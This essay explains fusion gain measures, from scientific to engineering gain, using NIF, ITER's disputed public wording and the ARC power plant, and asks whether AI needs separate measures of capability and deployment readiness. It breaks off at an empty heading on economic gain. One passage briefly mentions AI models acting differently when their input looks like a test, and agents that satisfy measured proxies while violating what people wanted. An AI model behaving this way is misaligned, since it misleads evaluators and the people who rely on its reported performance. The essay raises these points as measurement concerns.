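# Scientific gain and engineering gain in fusion, and whether AI needs a separate measure of deployment readiness

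## Scientific gain, engineering gain and the question they raise for AI

Researchers use two ratios, scientific gain and engineering gain, to judge fusion machines, which they hope will one day make electricity by joining atomic nuclei. Scientific gain is the power that fusion reactions release divided by the heating power that enters the machine. Engineering gain is the electricity that a fusion power plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity that it feeds back to itself. Researchers use both because a machine with a respectable scientific gain may still produce no surplus electricity. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a seemingly similar gap, since a system may score well on a test and still be unfit or unsafe for its intended job. Whether AI also needs separate measures of capability and readiness depends partly on how closely the two cases match.

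### How a fusion machine gains energy

Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Most planned plants would burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Because nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, the fuel has to be extremely hot before many of them collide hard enough to fuse. Machines that hold the fuel with magnets aim for 100 to 200 million degrees Celsius. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Operators heat it with microwaves or beams of fast particles, while other machines use lasers to crush and heat a small pellet of fuel. The plasma loses heat by radiation and conduction. Each deuterium-tritium reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium nucleus carries about a fifth of the energy and can stay in the plasma and warm it, while the neutron escapes and heats the surrounding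 structure. When the helium nuclei alone supply enough heat to cover all the losses, the plasma has reached ignition and needs no outside heating. Until then, operators have to keep supplying heat, and a gain figure compares the energy that comes out with the energy put in.

The answer depends on where one measures the input power. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) defines four gains, each with its own boundary. Fuel gain, which has the tightest boundary, is fusion power divided by the heating power that the fuel absorbs. Scientific gain, written Q_sci, is fusion power divided by the heating power that enters through the wall of the vacuum vessel, the sealed chamber around the plasma. ITER, the international machine under construction in France, has a target Q_sci of 10. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, reached a Q_sci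 of 4.13 in April 2025, according to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025).

The difference between fuel gain and scientific gain depends on how much of the heating energy entering the vessel is absorbed by the fuel. In a typical magnetic machine the fuel absorbs about 90 percent of the heating power, so the two gains are nearly equal and physicists often write "Q" for both. In a laser machine that first turns its light into X-rays, the imploding fuel absorbs only about 0.9 percent of the laser energy, so a fuel gain of 100 corresponds to a scientific gain of 0.9. Wurzel and Hsu prefer scientific gain for judging how much physics risk a design still carries, because it counts these losses, which are part of the design's physics.

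Wall-plug gain (Q_wp) divides fusion power by the electrical power that the experiment draws, so it also accounts for the inefficiency of the lasers or beam sources. Engineering gain (Q_eng) divides the electricity sent to the grid by the recirculating power, which is the part of a plant's electricity that it must use to keep running.

### From scientific gain to engineering gain

Simple bookkeeping connects the two. Suppose a plant feeds an amount of electricity P back to its heating system. The heating system turns a fraction η_E of it into heating power that reaches the vessel, so η_E × P goes in. Fusion adds Q_sci times that amount. The heating power itself does not vanish; in a steady state it leaves the vessel too, in other forms, which is why Wurzel (2026), in *Fusion Physics · Part 1*, points out that at a scientific gain of 10 eleven times as much power comes out as goes in. The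 total leaving the vessel is therefore η_E × P × (Q_sci + 1). Turbines or other equipment convert a fraction η_elec of this into electricity. Subtract the P that the plant needs for its own heating, divide what remains by P, and the result is

Q_eng = η_elec × η_E × (Q_sci + 1) − 1

If a magnetic plant with η_elec of 0.4, η_E of 0.7 and a scientific gain of 10 recirculates 100 megawatts, 70 megawatts reach the plasma, fusion adds 700, and 770 leave the vessel as heat. The turbines turn this heat into 308 megawatts of electricity. The plant takes back 100 and sells the other 208, so its engineering gain is about 2.1.

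Under the convention used here, a plant breaks even at an engineering gain of 0, where it covers its own needs and sells nothing. Some authors instead divide all the electricity the plant makes by the recirculating power, which puts break-even at 1 and makes every other value one higher. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles*, a 2024 textbook, gives both definitions. A reader who sees an engineering gain of 1 in the press needs to know which definition the writer used.

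A plant breaks even when Q_eng is zero, which requires a scientific gain of 1 / (η_elec × η_E) − 1. The table lists this break-even gain for four cases, along with the engineering gain each would have at a scientific gain of 10. The efficiencies in the last three rows come from Wurzel and Hsu.

| Case | η_elec | η_E | Q_sci at break-even | Q_eng when Q_sci is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawson's 1955 case | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
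| Magnetic plant | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Laser plant | 0.4 | 0.1 | 24 | −0.56 |
| Very efficient recovery | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 8.4 |

With the same scientific gain of 10, the magnetic plant sells twice as much electricity as it recirculates, while the laser plant must buy more than half of its heating electricity from the grid. This difference comes entirely from the equipment that makes the laser light. Real plants would need somewhat more than these figures because the formula omits pumps, cooling and other systems that draw power without heating the fuel.

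A plant would also have to do more than break even to be worth building. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb for practical power is that Q_sci × η_E, the wall-plug gain, should be at least 10. With a conversion efficiency of 0.4, that corresponds to an engineering gain of about 3, so the plant keeps a quarter of its electricity and sells the rest. They conservatively assume a heating efficiency of one half for magnetic plants, which would then need a scientific gain of about 20. Laser plants would need about 100. The true requirement depends on costs, and *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026) sets a separate threshold for economic gain.

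The plant in the bottom row of the table can sell power with a scientific gain below 1, because it recovers nearly all its heat as electricity and turns nearly all its recirculated electricity back into heating. Wurzel and Hsu give an example with a gain of 0.5. The plant turns 100 megawatts of electricity into 90 of heating, fusion adds 45, and the plant converts the resulting 135 into about 128 megawatts of electricity, of which it can sell 28. So a plant does not always need to reach scientific break-even to produce useful output. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because a steam turbine converts only 30 to 40 percent of heat into electricity. Efficiencies above 80 percent would probably require fuels that release nearly all their energy in charged particles, such as deuterium with helium-3 or hydrogen with boron. By the simplest estimate in *Introduction to Fusion Ignition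 Principles*, the helium-3 fuel is 18 times harder to burn than deuterium and tritium, and hydrogen-boron is more than 200 times harder.

### Lawson's criterion

John Lawson, a young engineer, made the first calculation of this sort in 1955. His colleagues were optimistic about fusion, and according to ITER's *Lawson's magic formula*, he wanted to prove to himself how large the task was. His report stayed classified until 1957. In the published paper, Lawson analyzed two idealized reactors. One sustains itself on the charged particles it traps. The other runs in pulses and loses all its reaction products, so it needs outside heating throughout each pulse.

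The pulsed reactor shows most easily where his criterion comes from. The operator pays twice: once to bring the fuel up to temperature, and then continuously to replace what the plasma radiates away. With n for the density of the fuel, T for its temperature in units of energy, V for its volume and τ for the length of the pulse, the fuel gain is

Q_fuel = (τ × P_F) / (τ × P_B + 3nTV)

where P_F is fusion power and P_B is radiated power. Both powers grow with the square of the density and otherwise depend, for a given volume, only on temperature. Dividing top and bottom by n² × V therefore leaves just two quantities that matter: the temperature, and the product of density and time, n × τ. A thin plasma that lasts long can do as well as a dense one that lasts an instant. Temperature is a different matter, because no amount of density or time makes up for fuel that is too cold. In a self-sustaining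 deuterium-tritium plasma the floor is about 50 million degrees, below which radiation outruns self-heating even with perfect confinement.

For a machine that runs steadily, the energy confinement time replaces the pulse length. This is the time the plasma takes to leak as much heat as it contains. At the most favorable temperature, density times confinement time has to rise only about sixfold to go from a fuel gain of 1 to ignition.

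Physicists today mostly use "Lawson criterion" to mean the conditions for ignition. Wurzel and Hsu, in their 2025 update, recall that Lawson himself was writing about a useful reactor, and that he set the threshold at a gain of 2 (first row of the table). He assumed that a plant could turn a third of its output into useful energy. The criterion is now treated as purely scientific, but it began as an estimate of usefulness that included the turbine's efficiency.

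### Benchmarks and readiness

Engineering gain measures a plant's usefulness but not its safety. A plant that leaked radioactive tritium but sold as much electricity as before would have the same engineering gain. An essay published by Harvard's Belfer Center lists the problems that tritium poses for maintenance, worker safety and public exposure to radiation, none of which concerns energy balance. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important axes, alongside economics and social acceptance, and count safety among the factors that affect the other two. An AI measure modelled on scientific and engineering gain can therefore be expected to capture usefulness at most.

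A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored under set conditions, that measures what an AI system can do. OpenAI's FrontierScience is a typical example. According to TIME, it has 100 questions in an olympiad tier and 60 in a research tier, all text-only, so it cannot test whether a model can run an experiment or read an image. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI, told the magazine he expected it to be "not that informative about when the models will be actually useful" in research, and added that a benchmark can hardly show this.

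Deployment readiness is whether a whole system, including its safeguards and users, is fit and safe for a given use. The same model may be ready to suggest newsletter titles but not to approve loans. Readiness has two parts, usefulness and safety, and each has its own vocabulary.

Reliability and time horizon describe a system's usefulness. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds when someone repeats a task or changes it slightly, and how predictable its failures are. A time horizon is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The other terms concern safety. Safeguards are the filters, monitoring, access limits and security around a model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. A safety case is a structured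 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction for AI between "epistemic rigor", by which he means scientific understanding of AI, and "operational rigor", which covers reliable performance and deployment. This differs from the distinction between benchmark scores and deployment readiness, since a benchmark score measures performance and may come with no scientific understanding. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Racing towards fusion and AI* applied an AI milestone to fusion, suggesting that a positive energy balance over the whole cycle would be fusion's "GPT-3 moment", after OpenAI's 2020 language model. Can fusion's two gains, in turn, serve as a pattern for measuring AI?

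### Five conditions for carrying the distinction over

The two gains work as a pair because of five features, and the pattern fits AI only as far as AI's measures share them.

1. Shared unit: both figures rest on the same unit.
2. Movable boundary: the figures differ in where the person measuring draws the boundary.
3. Known conversion: a known formula turns the first figure into the second.
4. No reversal: raising the first never lowers the second, other things equal.
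5. No reaction to being measured: the thing measured does not behave differently because someone measures it.

Fusion meets the condition of a shared unit because every quantity from the laser to the grid is measured in watts. AI benchmarks mostly report the share of tasks solved, while employers count hours or money. A conversion could bridge this gap. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that comparing what an agent and a human spend on a task requires both amounts to be in the same unit or converted into a common one, such as dollars.

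Glyph (2025) builds a ratio on this basis in *The Futzing Fraction*. It adds the time a person spends writing a prompt, waiting for the answer and checking it to the vendor's charge. It then divides the sum by the probability that the answer is right, and again by the time the person would have needed alone. A result above 1 means that the help uses more time and money than it saves. Suppose one attempt takes ten minutes, including six for checking, half the answers are right, and the person alone would need 25 minutes. The fraction is 0.8, a modest saving. If checking takes nine minutes, the fraction rises to 1.04 and the saving disappears, even though the model answers as well as before. Safety is harder to include because there is no agreed way to weigh an hour saved against a patient harmed.

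Glyph's fraction also shows what a movable boundary might look like in AI. The narrow boundary contains the model with its success rate, and the wider one adds the person who prompts and checks it, much as engineering gain includes the laser and the turbine. The parallel is fair as long as the wider boundary encloses the same process with its overheads added. It is weaker where deployment changes the task, for instance when real users ask for things that no benchmark includes.

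Known conversion is the most demanding of the five. Fusion's formula uses two efficiencies, and engineers can estimate both before the plant is built. To use a benchmark score in Glyph's fraction, one would have to know that the model succeeds as often on the office's tasks as on the benchmark's, and that the person checking catches every wrong answer. *The Benchmark Trap*, an essay on LessWrong, adds another reason for doubt, which is that a benchmark normally counts all errors equally, while in use some errors cost far more than others. Ten $10 mistakes cost less than two $1,000 mistakes. If no conversion exists, the analogy with fusion is weaker, but the case for measuring readiness separately is stronger, because nobody can calculate readiness from the score.

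Fusion's triple product also does not convert cleanly into gain. It is density multiplied by temperature and energy confinement time, and researchers like to use it to chart progress over the decades. An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached the triple product marked on one chart as scientific break-even for magnetic machines, but its temperature was far too low to break even. Wurzel and Hsu explain in the 2025 paper that in the best laser shots, the triple product falls as the gain rises, because a stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner.

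No such reversal can happen between scientific and engineering gain if other things are equal. Each extra point of scientific gain adds 0.28 to the engineering gain of the magnetic plant in the table and 0.04 to that of the laser plant. A laser plant with a scientific gain of 20 falls short of engineering break-even while a magnetic plant with a gain of 5 passes it, but only because the two plants have different efficiencies. The corresponding test for AI is to hold users and safeguards fixed and put in a more capable model. Usefulness will probably rise, but safety may not if the added ability serves harmful purposes as well as harmless ones.

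Counting the neutrons a plasma releases does not change their number, but Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a design sometimes overstate its results, especially in unpublished material, by using the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time. Other physicists can catch that error by redoing the arithmetic. In AI, a test can affect the model's behavior, because developers can train a model toward the test, and a model may act differently when its input looks like one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "counterfeit utility" for the output of agents that satisfy measurable proxies while violating what people wanted but did not measure. A readiness score would be vulnerable to the same problem as a capability benchmark, since a developer whose release depends on the score has a strong incentive to train for it.

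## The National Ignition Facility and ITER: what their gain figures leave out

On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers put in. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of light. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* gave an initial fusion yield of 3.15 MJ, and *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) later put it at 3.1 ± 0.16 MJ. Either figure makes the scientific gain about 1.5. But NIF used 300 to 400 MJ of electricity to charge the capacitors that fire the lasers, so the wall-plug gain, which compares the yield with that electricity, was about 0.01.

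Physics World reported that the reaction had produced more energy "than was needed to power the reaction". That is true if only the energy delivered to the target is counted. Hurricane (2023), chief scientist of the laboratory's laser fusion program, cautioned in *Lessons from fusion ignition and the implications for fusion energy science* that a target gain above 1 is not net energy gain, because the facility consumes so much energy.

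### One shot, four gains

NIF loses most of its energy before any reaches the fuel. The laser beams enter a metal cylinder about 11 millimeters tall and heat its inner wall, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays strip the surface from a diamond capsule 2 millimeters across, and the recoil drives the fuel inward at nearly 400 kilometers a second. In Hurricane's energy budget, the capsule absorbs 150 to 250 kilojoules and the fuel only 10 to 20. Physicists can compute a gain at each stage, and the table lists these gains for three shots. Its last row assumes that every shot used 300 to 400 megajoules of electricity.

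| Fusion energy divided by | August 2021 | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy absorbed by the fuel | 73 | 173 | – |
| Energy absorbed by the capsule | 5.8 | 12 | – |
| Laser light entering the target (scientific gain) | 0.72 | 1.5 | 4.13 |
| Electricity stored for the lasers (wall-plug gain) | 0.003–0.004 | 0.008–0.010 | 0.02–0.03 |

The December 2022 shot had a gain of 173 or 0.01, depending on where the system boundary is drawn. The names of the ratios can mislead here too. Hurricane calls the ratio in the last row "engineering gain", although it includes no electricity output.

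NIF's record shot, on 7 April 2025, produced 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, a review of the year by the facility's director, reports no higher yield as of February 2026. Scientific gain had nearly tripled since December 2022, and wall-plug gain had risen in the same proportion, but only to 2 or 3 percent. To release as much energy as it draws, NIF would need a yield of at least 300 MJ, some 35 times the record. To generate that much electricity, using turbines that convert 40 percent of heat, it would need 750 MJ or more. For comparison, Hurricane puts the average American home's electricity use at 30 kilowatt-hours a day, or 108 MJ. At that rate the record shot would run one home for about two hours if all of its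 heat could be turned into electricity.

Brunton expects an upgraded laser, if funded, to deliver 2.6 MJ from 2032 and produce yields above 30 MJ. A yield of 30 MJ would be a scientific gain of 11.5, higher than ITER's target. The wall-plug gain would be at most 0.1, even if the larger laser drew no more electricity than the present one.

The record gain also shows only the best result, so in the first section's terms it measures capability but not reliability. A February 2025 shot at NIF with the same target design yielded 5 MJ, a gain of 2.4. The laboratory attributes the improvement in April to a better-made target and better laser delivery. After the August 2021 shot, physicists fired five similar ones, and small asymmetries and impurities cut the yields by factors of roughly two to five. Abu-Shawareb attributes this spread to how close the shots were to the ignition threshold, where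 a slight flaw has a large effect. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025) describes a later experiment that used a modified target with windows in it and yielded 2.4 MJ.

NIF is still useful despite this, because its main customer does not want electricity. Brunton reports that NIF used the output of a recent ignition shot to help certify that a nuclear warhead, the W87-1, can survive radiation. That purpose depends on the yield and hardly at all on how much electricity NIF uses, so even a measure of usefulness has to state the intended use.

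### Two meanings of ignition

The August 2021 shot released 1.3 MJ of fusion energy, nearly eight times the previous record, from 1.89 MJ of laser light. Whether it achieved ignition depends on the definition. It met the Lawson criterion because the fuel heated itself faster than it cooled. With a scientific gain of 0.72, it did not meet the US National Academy of Sciences' 1997 definition, which requires a fusion yield greater than the laser energy (a gain above 1).

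The laboratory stopped short of declaring ignition at the time, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*. Two years later, Hurricane dated ignition to August 2021 and scientific break-even to December 2022. Kritcher (2023) wrote in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* that the December shot "meets all definitions".

Each definition has a weakness. Anyone can check the Academy's by comparing two energies, but the result depends partly on the metal cylinder. The same burn could fail the test in a cylinder that wasted more laser light. The Lawson test concerns only the plasma, but physicists have to infer the result from neutrons and X-rays because they can't directly measure the temperature of something that burns for less than a ten-billionth of a second. The laboratory was prudent to wait for a shot that passed both tests.

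### ITER's electrical balance

ITER's scientific gain of 10 is a design target for a machine that has not yet run. In its *FAQs*, the project promises 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, for 400 to 600 seconds at a time. A second planned mode, described in a lecture (ITER, 2025), would run for 1,000 to 3,000 seconds at a gain of 5. On the current schedule, the machine reaches full magnetic energy in 2036, using hydrogen and deuterium, and begins burning deuterium and tritium in 2039. These dates are three and four years later, respectively, than in the 2016 plan. Routine operation at high gain is planned for a second deuterium-tritium phase after that.

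ITER will have no turbine. The project says generating equipment would have raised the cost and produced little, because an experiment runs in irregular bursts. The 50 MW of heating and 500 MW of fusion power would leave the vessel as 550 MW of heat, which a turbine system with 40 percent efficiency would convert to 220 MW of electricity. A common estimate of the site's draw during a pulse is 300 MW, so ITER would still have a net loss of 80 MW and an engineering gain of about −0.27.

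Steven Krivit (2023), a science writer who publishes the website New Energy Times, gives the same loss, "at best", in *ITER's net loss*, a letter to Physics Today. He divides the 300 MW into 150 MW for the heating systems, which deliver only a third of the power they draw, and at least 150 MW for helium refrigerators, water pumps, vacuum pumps and other equipment. His letter corrected an earlier one by Wallace Manheimer, also a critic of ITER, who had counted only the electricity for heating and so found a small surplus.

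A lower estimate of about 200 MW comes from the website of JT-60SA, a fusion machine in Japan. Krivit (2018), in *ITER Power Values*, reproduces the page and praises it as candid. The page assumes that the heating systems are 40 percent efficient, so they would draw 125 MW, leaving about 75 MW for everything else. It also counts the heat from further reactions that occur when neutrons strike the surrounding materials, which adds about a fifth to the fusion power.

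| Estimate | Heat counted (MW) | Share converted | Electricity made (MW) | Electricity drawn (MW) | Balance (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manheimer | 500 | one third | 170 | 150, heating only | +20 |
| JT-60SA website | 600–650 | one third | 200 | 200, whole site | 0 |
| Krivit | 550 | 40% | 220 | 300, whole site | −80 |

The higher figure for the draw has somewhat better support. Krivit obtained it from three senior fusion scientists, including a former head of Britain's fusion laboratory, and later found it in the record of a German parliamentary hearing from 2001. *Feeding the beast*, an article on the website of the Polish plasma institute IFPiLM, also supports it, stating that ITER will need on average three to four times the 100 MW that Tore Supra, an older French machine next door, takes for a shot.

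ITER's own figures do not establish how much power it will use. ITER's *Power supply* gives a range of 110 MW to 620 MW, with the top figure for peaks of 30 seconds. That figure appears to be the sum of two capacities. US ITER's *Steady State Electrical Network* (2026) rates the network that feeds cooling, refrigeration and buildings at 120 MW. A separate supply feeds the magnets and heating, and an ITER design document caps it at 500 MW, of which up to 400 MW can flow steadily while the plasma burns. Both capacities are limits on what the wiring may carry, and actual use could be well below them.

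The formula from the first section gives ITER an engineering gain of +0.47, a surplus, if its scientific gain is 10, its heating is one-third efficient and it converts 40 percent of its heat to electricity. But the formula counts only the 150 MW of electricity used for heating, and including the pumps and refrigerators turns the surplus into a deficit. Converting scientific gain to engineering gain is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of the plant's other electricity use, and two informed estimates of ITER's total draw differ by 100 MW.

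These balances cover only the minutes when the plasma burns. The JT-60SA page mentions a cycle of 7 minutes of operation in every 30, with some equipment running throughout. If the site draws 300 MW during the burn and 110 MW for the other 23 minutes, the imaginary turbine would supply almost three quarters of ITER's electricity during the burn, but only about a third over the whole cycle. Assuming a turbine is also generous because, as the same page notes, ITER has none to feed and so can use low-temperature coolant, which makes safety and licensing easier but would make poor steam.

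### The dispute over "input power"

ITER's technical objectives of 2001 called for 500 MW of fusion power "with the injection of 50 MW of auxiliary power". Later public statements were less precise. In 2008 Neil Calder, then ITER's spokesman, gave communicators from the partner countries the message "Input power 50 MW - output power 500 MW". ITER's website later stated the goal as "to deliver ten times the power it consumes". Rezwan, a participant in a fusion forum, copied that passage there with approval, so the evidence for it does not come only from ITER's critics.

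Krivit noticed the problem while checking figures for a book. He wrote to ITER's director-general, Bernard Bigot, in May 2017 and published his criticism that October. Krivit's *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives* gives a dated record of the changes. On 5 November 2017, ITER still promised 500 MW of "output power" on its press page, ten times the energy put in. A day later, the page referred to 50 MW "injected into the tokamak via the systems that heat the plasma". (A tokamak is ITER's type of magnetic machine.) That December, ITER's press release *World's Most Complex Machine is 50 Percent Completed* (2017) described the 500 MW as thermal power. ITER revised further pages in early 2018, and Bigot corrected some others after Krivit wrote to him again that June.

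The old wording had misled people with good access to the project. Krivit (2019) quotes the European Commission, which represents ITER's largest funder, as saying that ITER would produce "significantly more than required to operate the machine". In December 2017 the website of ITER's Korean agency described a plant producing 500 MW of electricity. WHYY's *A fusion experiment promised to be the next step* reports that a representative said at a 2014 congressional hearing that ITER would produce at least ten times the energy it consumes, and that the witness from ITER's governing body did not correct him.

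ITER answers that plasma gain was always the scientific goal. It argues that the electricity for magnets and refrigeration "has no bearing on the thermal power balance of the plasma itself", and that commercial plants will face a different test, which counts everything the facility consumes. ITER's staff have disagreed about the public wording. Michel Claessens, a former head of communications, told WHYY that the wording had been too vague or incorrect, that it made a good selling argument, and that correcting it took several years. His successor, Laban Coblentz, denied that there was any great public deception and doubted that most people had any idea what the gain figure meant. Mark Henderson, a physicist at ITER, distinguished a "Q-physics" of 10 from a "Q-engineering" of about 1. For the second figure, he used the convention in which 1 is break-even and counted only the 150 MW that the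 heating systems draw.

ITER's account of its goal is correct, and the 2001 objectives support it. Krivit is also correct that the public statements described something else, since they put the machine's power consumption at 50 MW when it draws 200 or 300 MW. The evidence of an intent to mislead is weaker. Calder told Krivit in 2020 that senior staff had given him the figures and that he had not known they were inaccurate. Krivit's standard is sometimes too strict. *ITER True and False* (Krivit, 2018) calls even "500 MW of fusion power" misleading, although it is the correct technical term.

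The correction remains incomplete. The FAQs still refer in places to 50 MW injected "in the systems that heat the plasma". Taken literally, that is wrong, because those systems draw 125 to 150 MW and deliver 50 MW to the plasma. A 2020 press release equated ITER's heat with 200 MW of electricity, enough for 200,000 homes, without subtracting the electricity the site would use. In 2021 Bigot told the French Senate that, counting the compressors and other equipment, the ratio would be "between three and five". With 500 MW of heat, that implies a draw of 100 to 167 MW, below even the lower estimate.

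### What a gain of 10 would establish

The figure of 10 answers a question about physics. Since the helium nuclei leave their fifth of the fusion energy in the plasma, a plasma with a scientific gain of Q_sci heats itself with Q_sci / 5 watts for every watt that operators supply. The share of the heating that comes from the plasma's own reactions is therefore

Q_sci / (Q_sci + 5)

At a gain of 5, helium nuclei supply half of the plasma's heating. At a gain of 10 they supply two thirds, or 100 MW compared with 50 MW from outside. The best gain of any magnetic machine so far is 0.67, which the European machine JET reached in 1997. By the same formula, helium nuclei supplied about 12 percent of the heating in that experiment. In a filing with the US National Academies, Krivit points out that JET's heat output in the experiment was less than 2 percent of the electricity it consumed. JET was therefore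 much further from breaking even overall than 0.67 might suggest, but this doesn't change the 12 percent.

Physicists call a plasma that supplies more than half of its own heating a burning plasma. NIF has made burning plasmas that lasted a tiny fraction of a second, but no magnetic machine has made one. Holding one for several minutes would show whether it stays stable when most of the heat comes from its own reactions, which operators cannot simply turn down. Engineering gain would be the wrong measure for this purpose, since a more efficient refrigerator would raise it but researchers would learn nothing about plasma. It is the right measure for selling electricity, and Henderson thinks a commercial reactor would need a scientific gain of about 40.

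ITER's gain ratio caused trouble because it was quoted without stating what it counted as input and output. Fusion measures both in the same unit, the first of the five conditions, so a reader can easily subtract 50 from 500 and take the remainder for surplus power. ITER could have prevented this with one sentence saying, for example, that the plasma should give off 500 MW of heat for every 50 MW of heating that reaches it, but the plant will draw several times that 50 MW in electricity and generate none.

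An AI developer who reports that a model solved 80 percent of a benchmark's tasks can add a similar sentence saying how many attempts the model had at each task and whether the cost includes the people who prepared the tasks and checked the answers. The developer could also report the spread of results. A reader who sees only the 8.6 MJ that NIF produced in April 2025 would not guess that the same design had produced 5 MJ six weeks earlier.

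## The ARC power plant: what fusion measures besides engineering gain

No fusion machine has sold electricity yet, and neither NIF nor ITER ever will. ARC is a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, plans to build in Virginia in the early 2030s to supply the grid. Five physics papers on its design appeared in June 2026. In *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant*, the company forecasts about 1,100 MW of fusion power and 400 MW of electricity left over to sell. ARC's magnetic field would be about twice as strong as ITER's, which allows a smaller machine. ARC would run in 15-minute pulses with one-minute pauses and deliver electricity throughout.

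### ARC's two gains

*Enhanced alpha channeling with spin-polarized fuel* (2026) gives ARC's design point as 1,130 MW of fusion power at a scientific gain of 51, which implies about 22 MW of heating. According to an article reposted on Slashdot, a technology news site, the plant would generate 500 MW of electricity, use 100 MW itself and send 400 MW to the grid, so its engineering gain would be 4.

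The formula from the first section gives an engineering gain of nearly 14 for the same plant, if 40 percent of the heat becomes electricity and the heating systems are 70 percent efficient. Those systems would draw only about 32 MW. The plant would use another 68 MW for pumps, refrigerators and other equipment that the formula omits. Even if the plasma needed no outside heating, which would make the scientific gain infinite, the engineering gain would rise only to about 6.

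The design's history follows the same pattern. The design in the original study, *ARC* (2014), had a scientific gain of about 13.6. For an earlier ARC design of this kind, *Electric Power Enhancement using Spin-Polarized Fuel in Fusion Power Plants* (2025) gives 190 MW of net electricity and 93 MW of recirculating power, an engineering gain of 2.0. (The paper reports 3.05 because it uses a definition that puts break-even at 1.) Scientific gain has since nearly quadrupled, while engineering gain has doubled.

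All of these figures come from models. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (Saltzman, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives predictions of roughly 900 to 1,300 MW for ARC's fusion power and notes that the more detailed models generally predict less. *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (Hall, Howard and colleagues, 2026) cites a prediction near the bottom of that range, with a scientific gain of 38.9. It also models the machine at three quarters of its planned plasma current, mainly because that case takes less computation to simulate. The table shows the implications for electricity in each case, assuming that output rises and falls with fusion power and the plant always uses 100 MW itself.

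| Case | Fusion power (MW) | Scientific gain | Electricity to the grid (MW) | Engineering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced current | 511 | 21.7 | 126 | 1.3 |
| Low prediction | 900 | 38.9 | 298 | 3.0 |
| Design point | 1,130 | 51 | 400 | 4.0 |
| High prediction | 1,300 | about 59 | 475 | 4.8 |

If fusion power falls a fifth below the design value, the plant has a quarter less electricity to sell. In the reduced-current case, the plant has twice ITER's target scientific gain but sells only slightly more electricity than it uses.

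Saltzman and colleagues looked for better ways to run the same machine and found that changing the plasma's shape, density and impurities could increase fusion power by about 30 percent. A more elongated plasma could raise the increase to 65 percent, but holding it in place would require extra equipment, which might add to the cost.

### What SPARC will test

To check such predictions, the company is building SPARC, a smaller tokamak in Massachusetts. SPARC is meant to reach a scientific gain above 1, which no magnetic machine has done, and is designed to exceed 10. Shankland (2026), the company's head of content, wrote in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* on 28 August that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". By that date, the company had tested 13 of the large magnets that surround the plasma. The first runs are only meant to produce a plasma, and operators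 will then raise the power gradually.

SPARC's pulses will last about ten seconds, because the machine has no active cooling. In Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Four CFS physicists answer your burning questions about our ARC power plant*, Jon Hillesheim argues that this is long enough, because it is more than ten times the expected energy confinement time of about 0.8 seconds. The argument is sound for the plasma, which settles quickly, but it applies less to ARC's walls, which must withstand 15-minute pulses for months.

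The company also wants to use SPARC to learn how to remove heat at high power and how disruptions, which are sudden collapses of the plasma, behave at high currents. According to *ARC disruption physics and strategy* (2026), a disruption can melt the surface of the inner wall and put strong electromagnetic loads on the surrounding metal. The company is designing ARC to survive about one disruption a day and restart quickly. A scientific gain measured during a good pulse would not account for these interruptions.

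Commonwealth Fusion Systems goes too far when it writes, "Once SPARC works, we know ARC plants will, too," because SPARC will not make tritium. ARC has to make its own from lithium in a bath of molten salt around the plasma chamber, and at its design power it would burn about 170 grams in a full day of fusion. The company plans to develop tritium production separately, build a test loop for the molten salt and combine everything for the first time in ARC. A plant with a scientific gain of 51 but no working tritium supply would soon run out of fuel.

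### Milestones beyond gain

Donné, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond power gain*, propose three categories of milestones for any fusion concept. These are plasma performance, which includes gain; the readiness of the engineering, technology and materials for a demonstration; and systems engineering, the work of turning a concept into a complete plant. They want all three to advance together, guided by commercial viability from the start, rather than have a project finish its physics before its engineering, because a late discovery about materials or fuel can force changes throughout the plant.

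SPARC mainly addresses plasma performance, though its magnets and heat-removal equipment also count toward engineering maturity. Tritium production is also part of engineering maturity, while integrating it with the magnets, turbines and remote maintenance is systems engineering. Unlike the two gains, these categories cannot be combined into one number or calculated from one another. Donné and colleagues call for quantitative measures of every critical part, so that a strong result in one cannot hide a weak result in another.

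Two of Wurzel and Hsu's three axes, economics and social acceptance, extend beyond the plant itself. A plant could meet every technical milestone and still cost too much or be rejected by its neighbors. Economics now has its own gain figure.

### Economic Q

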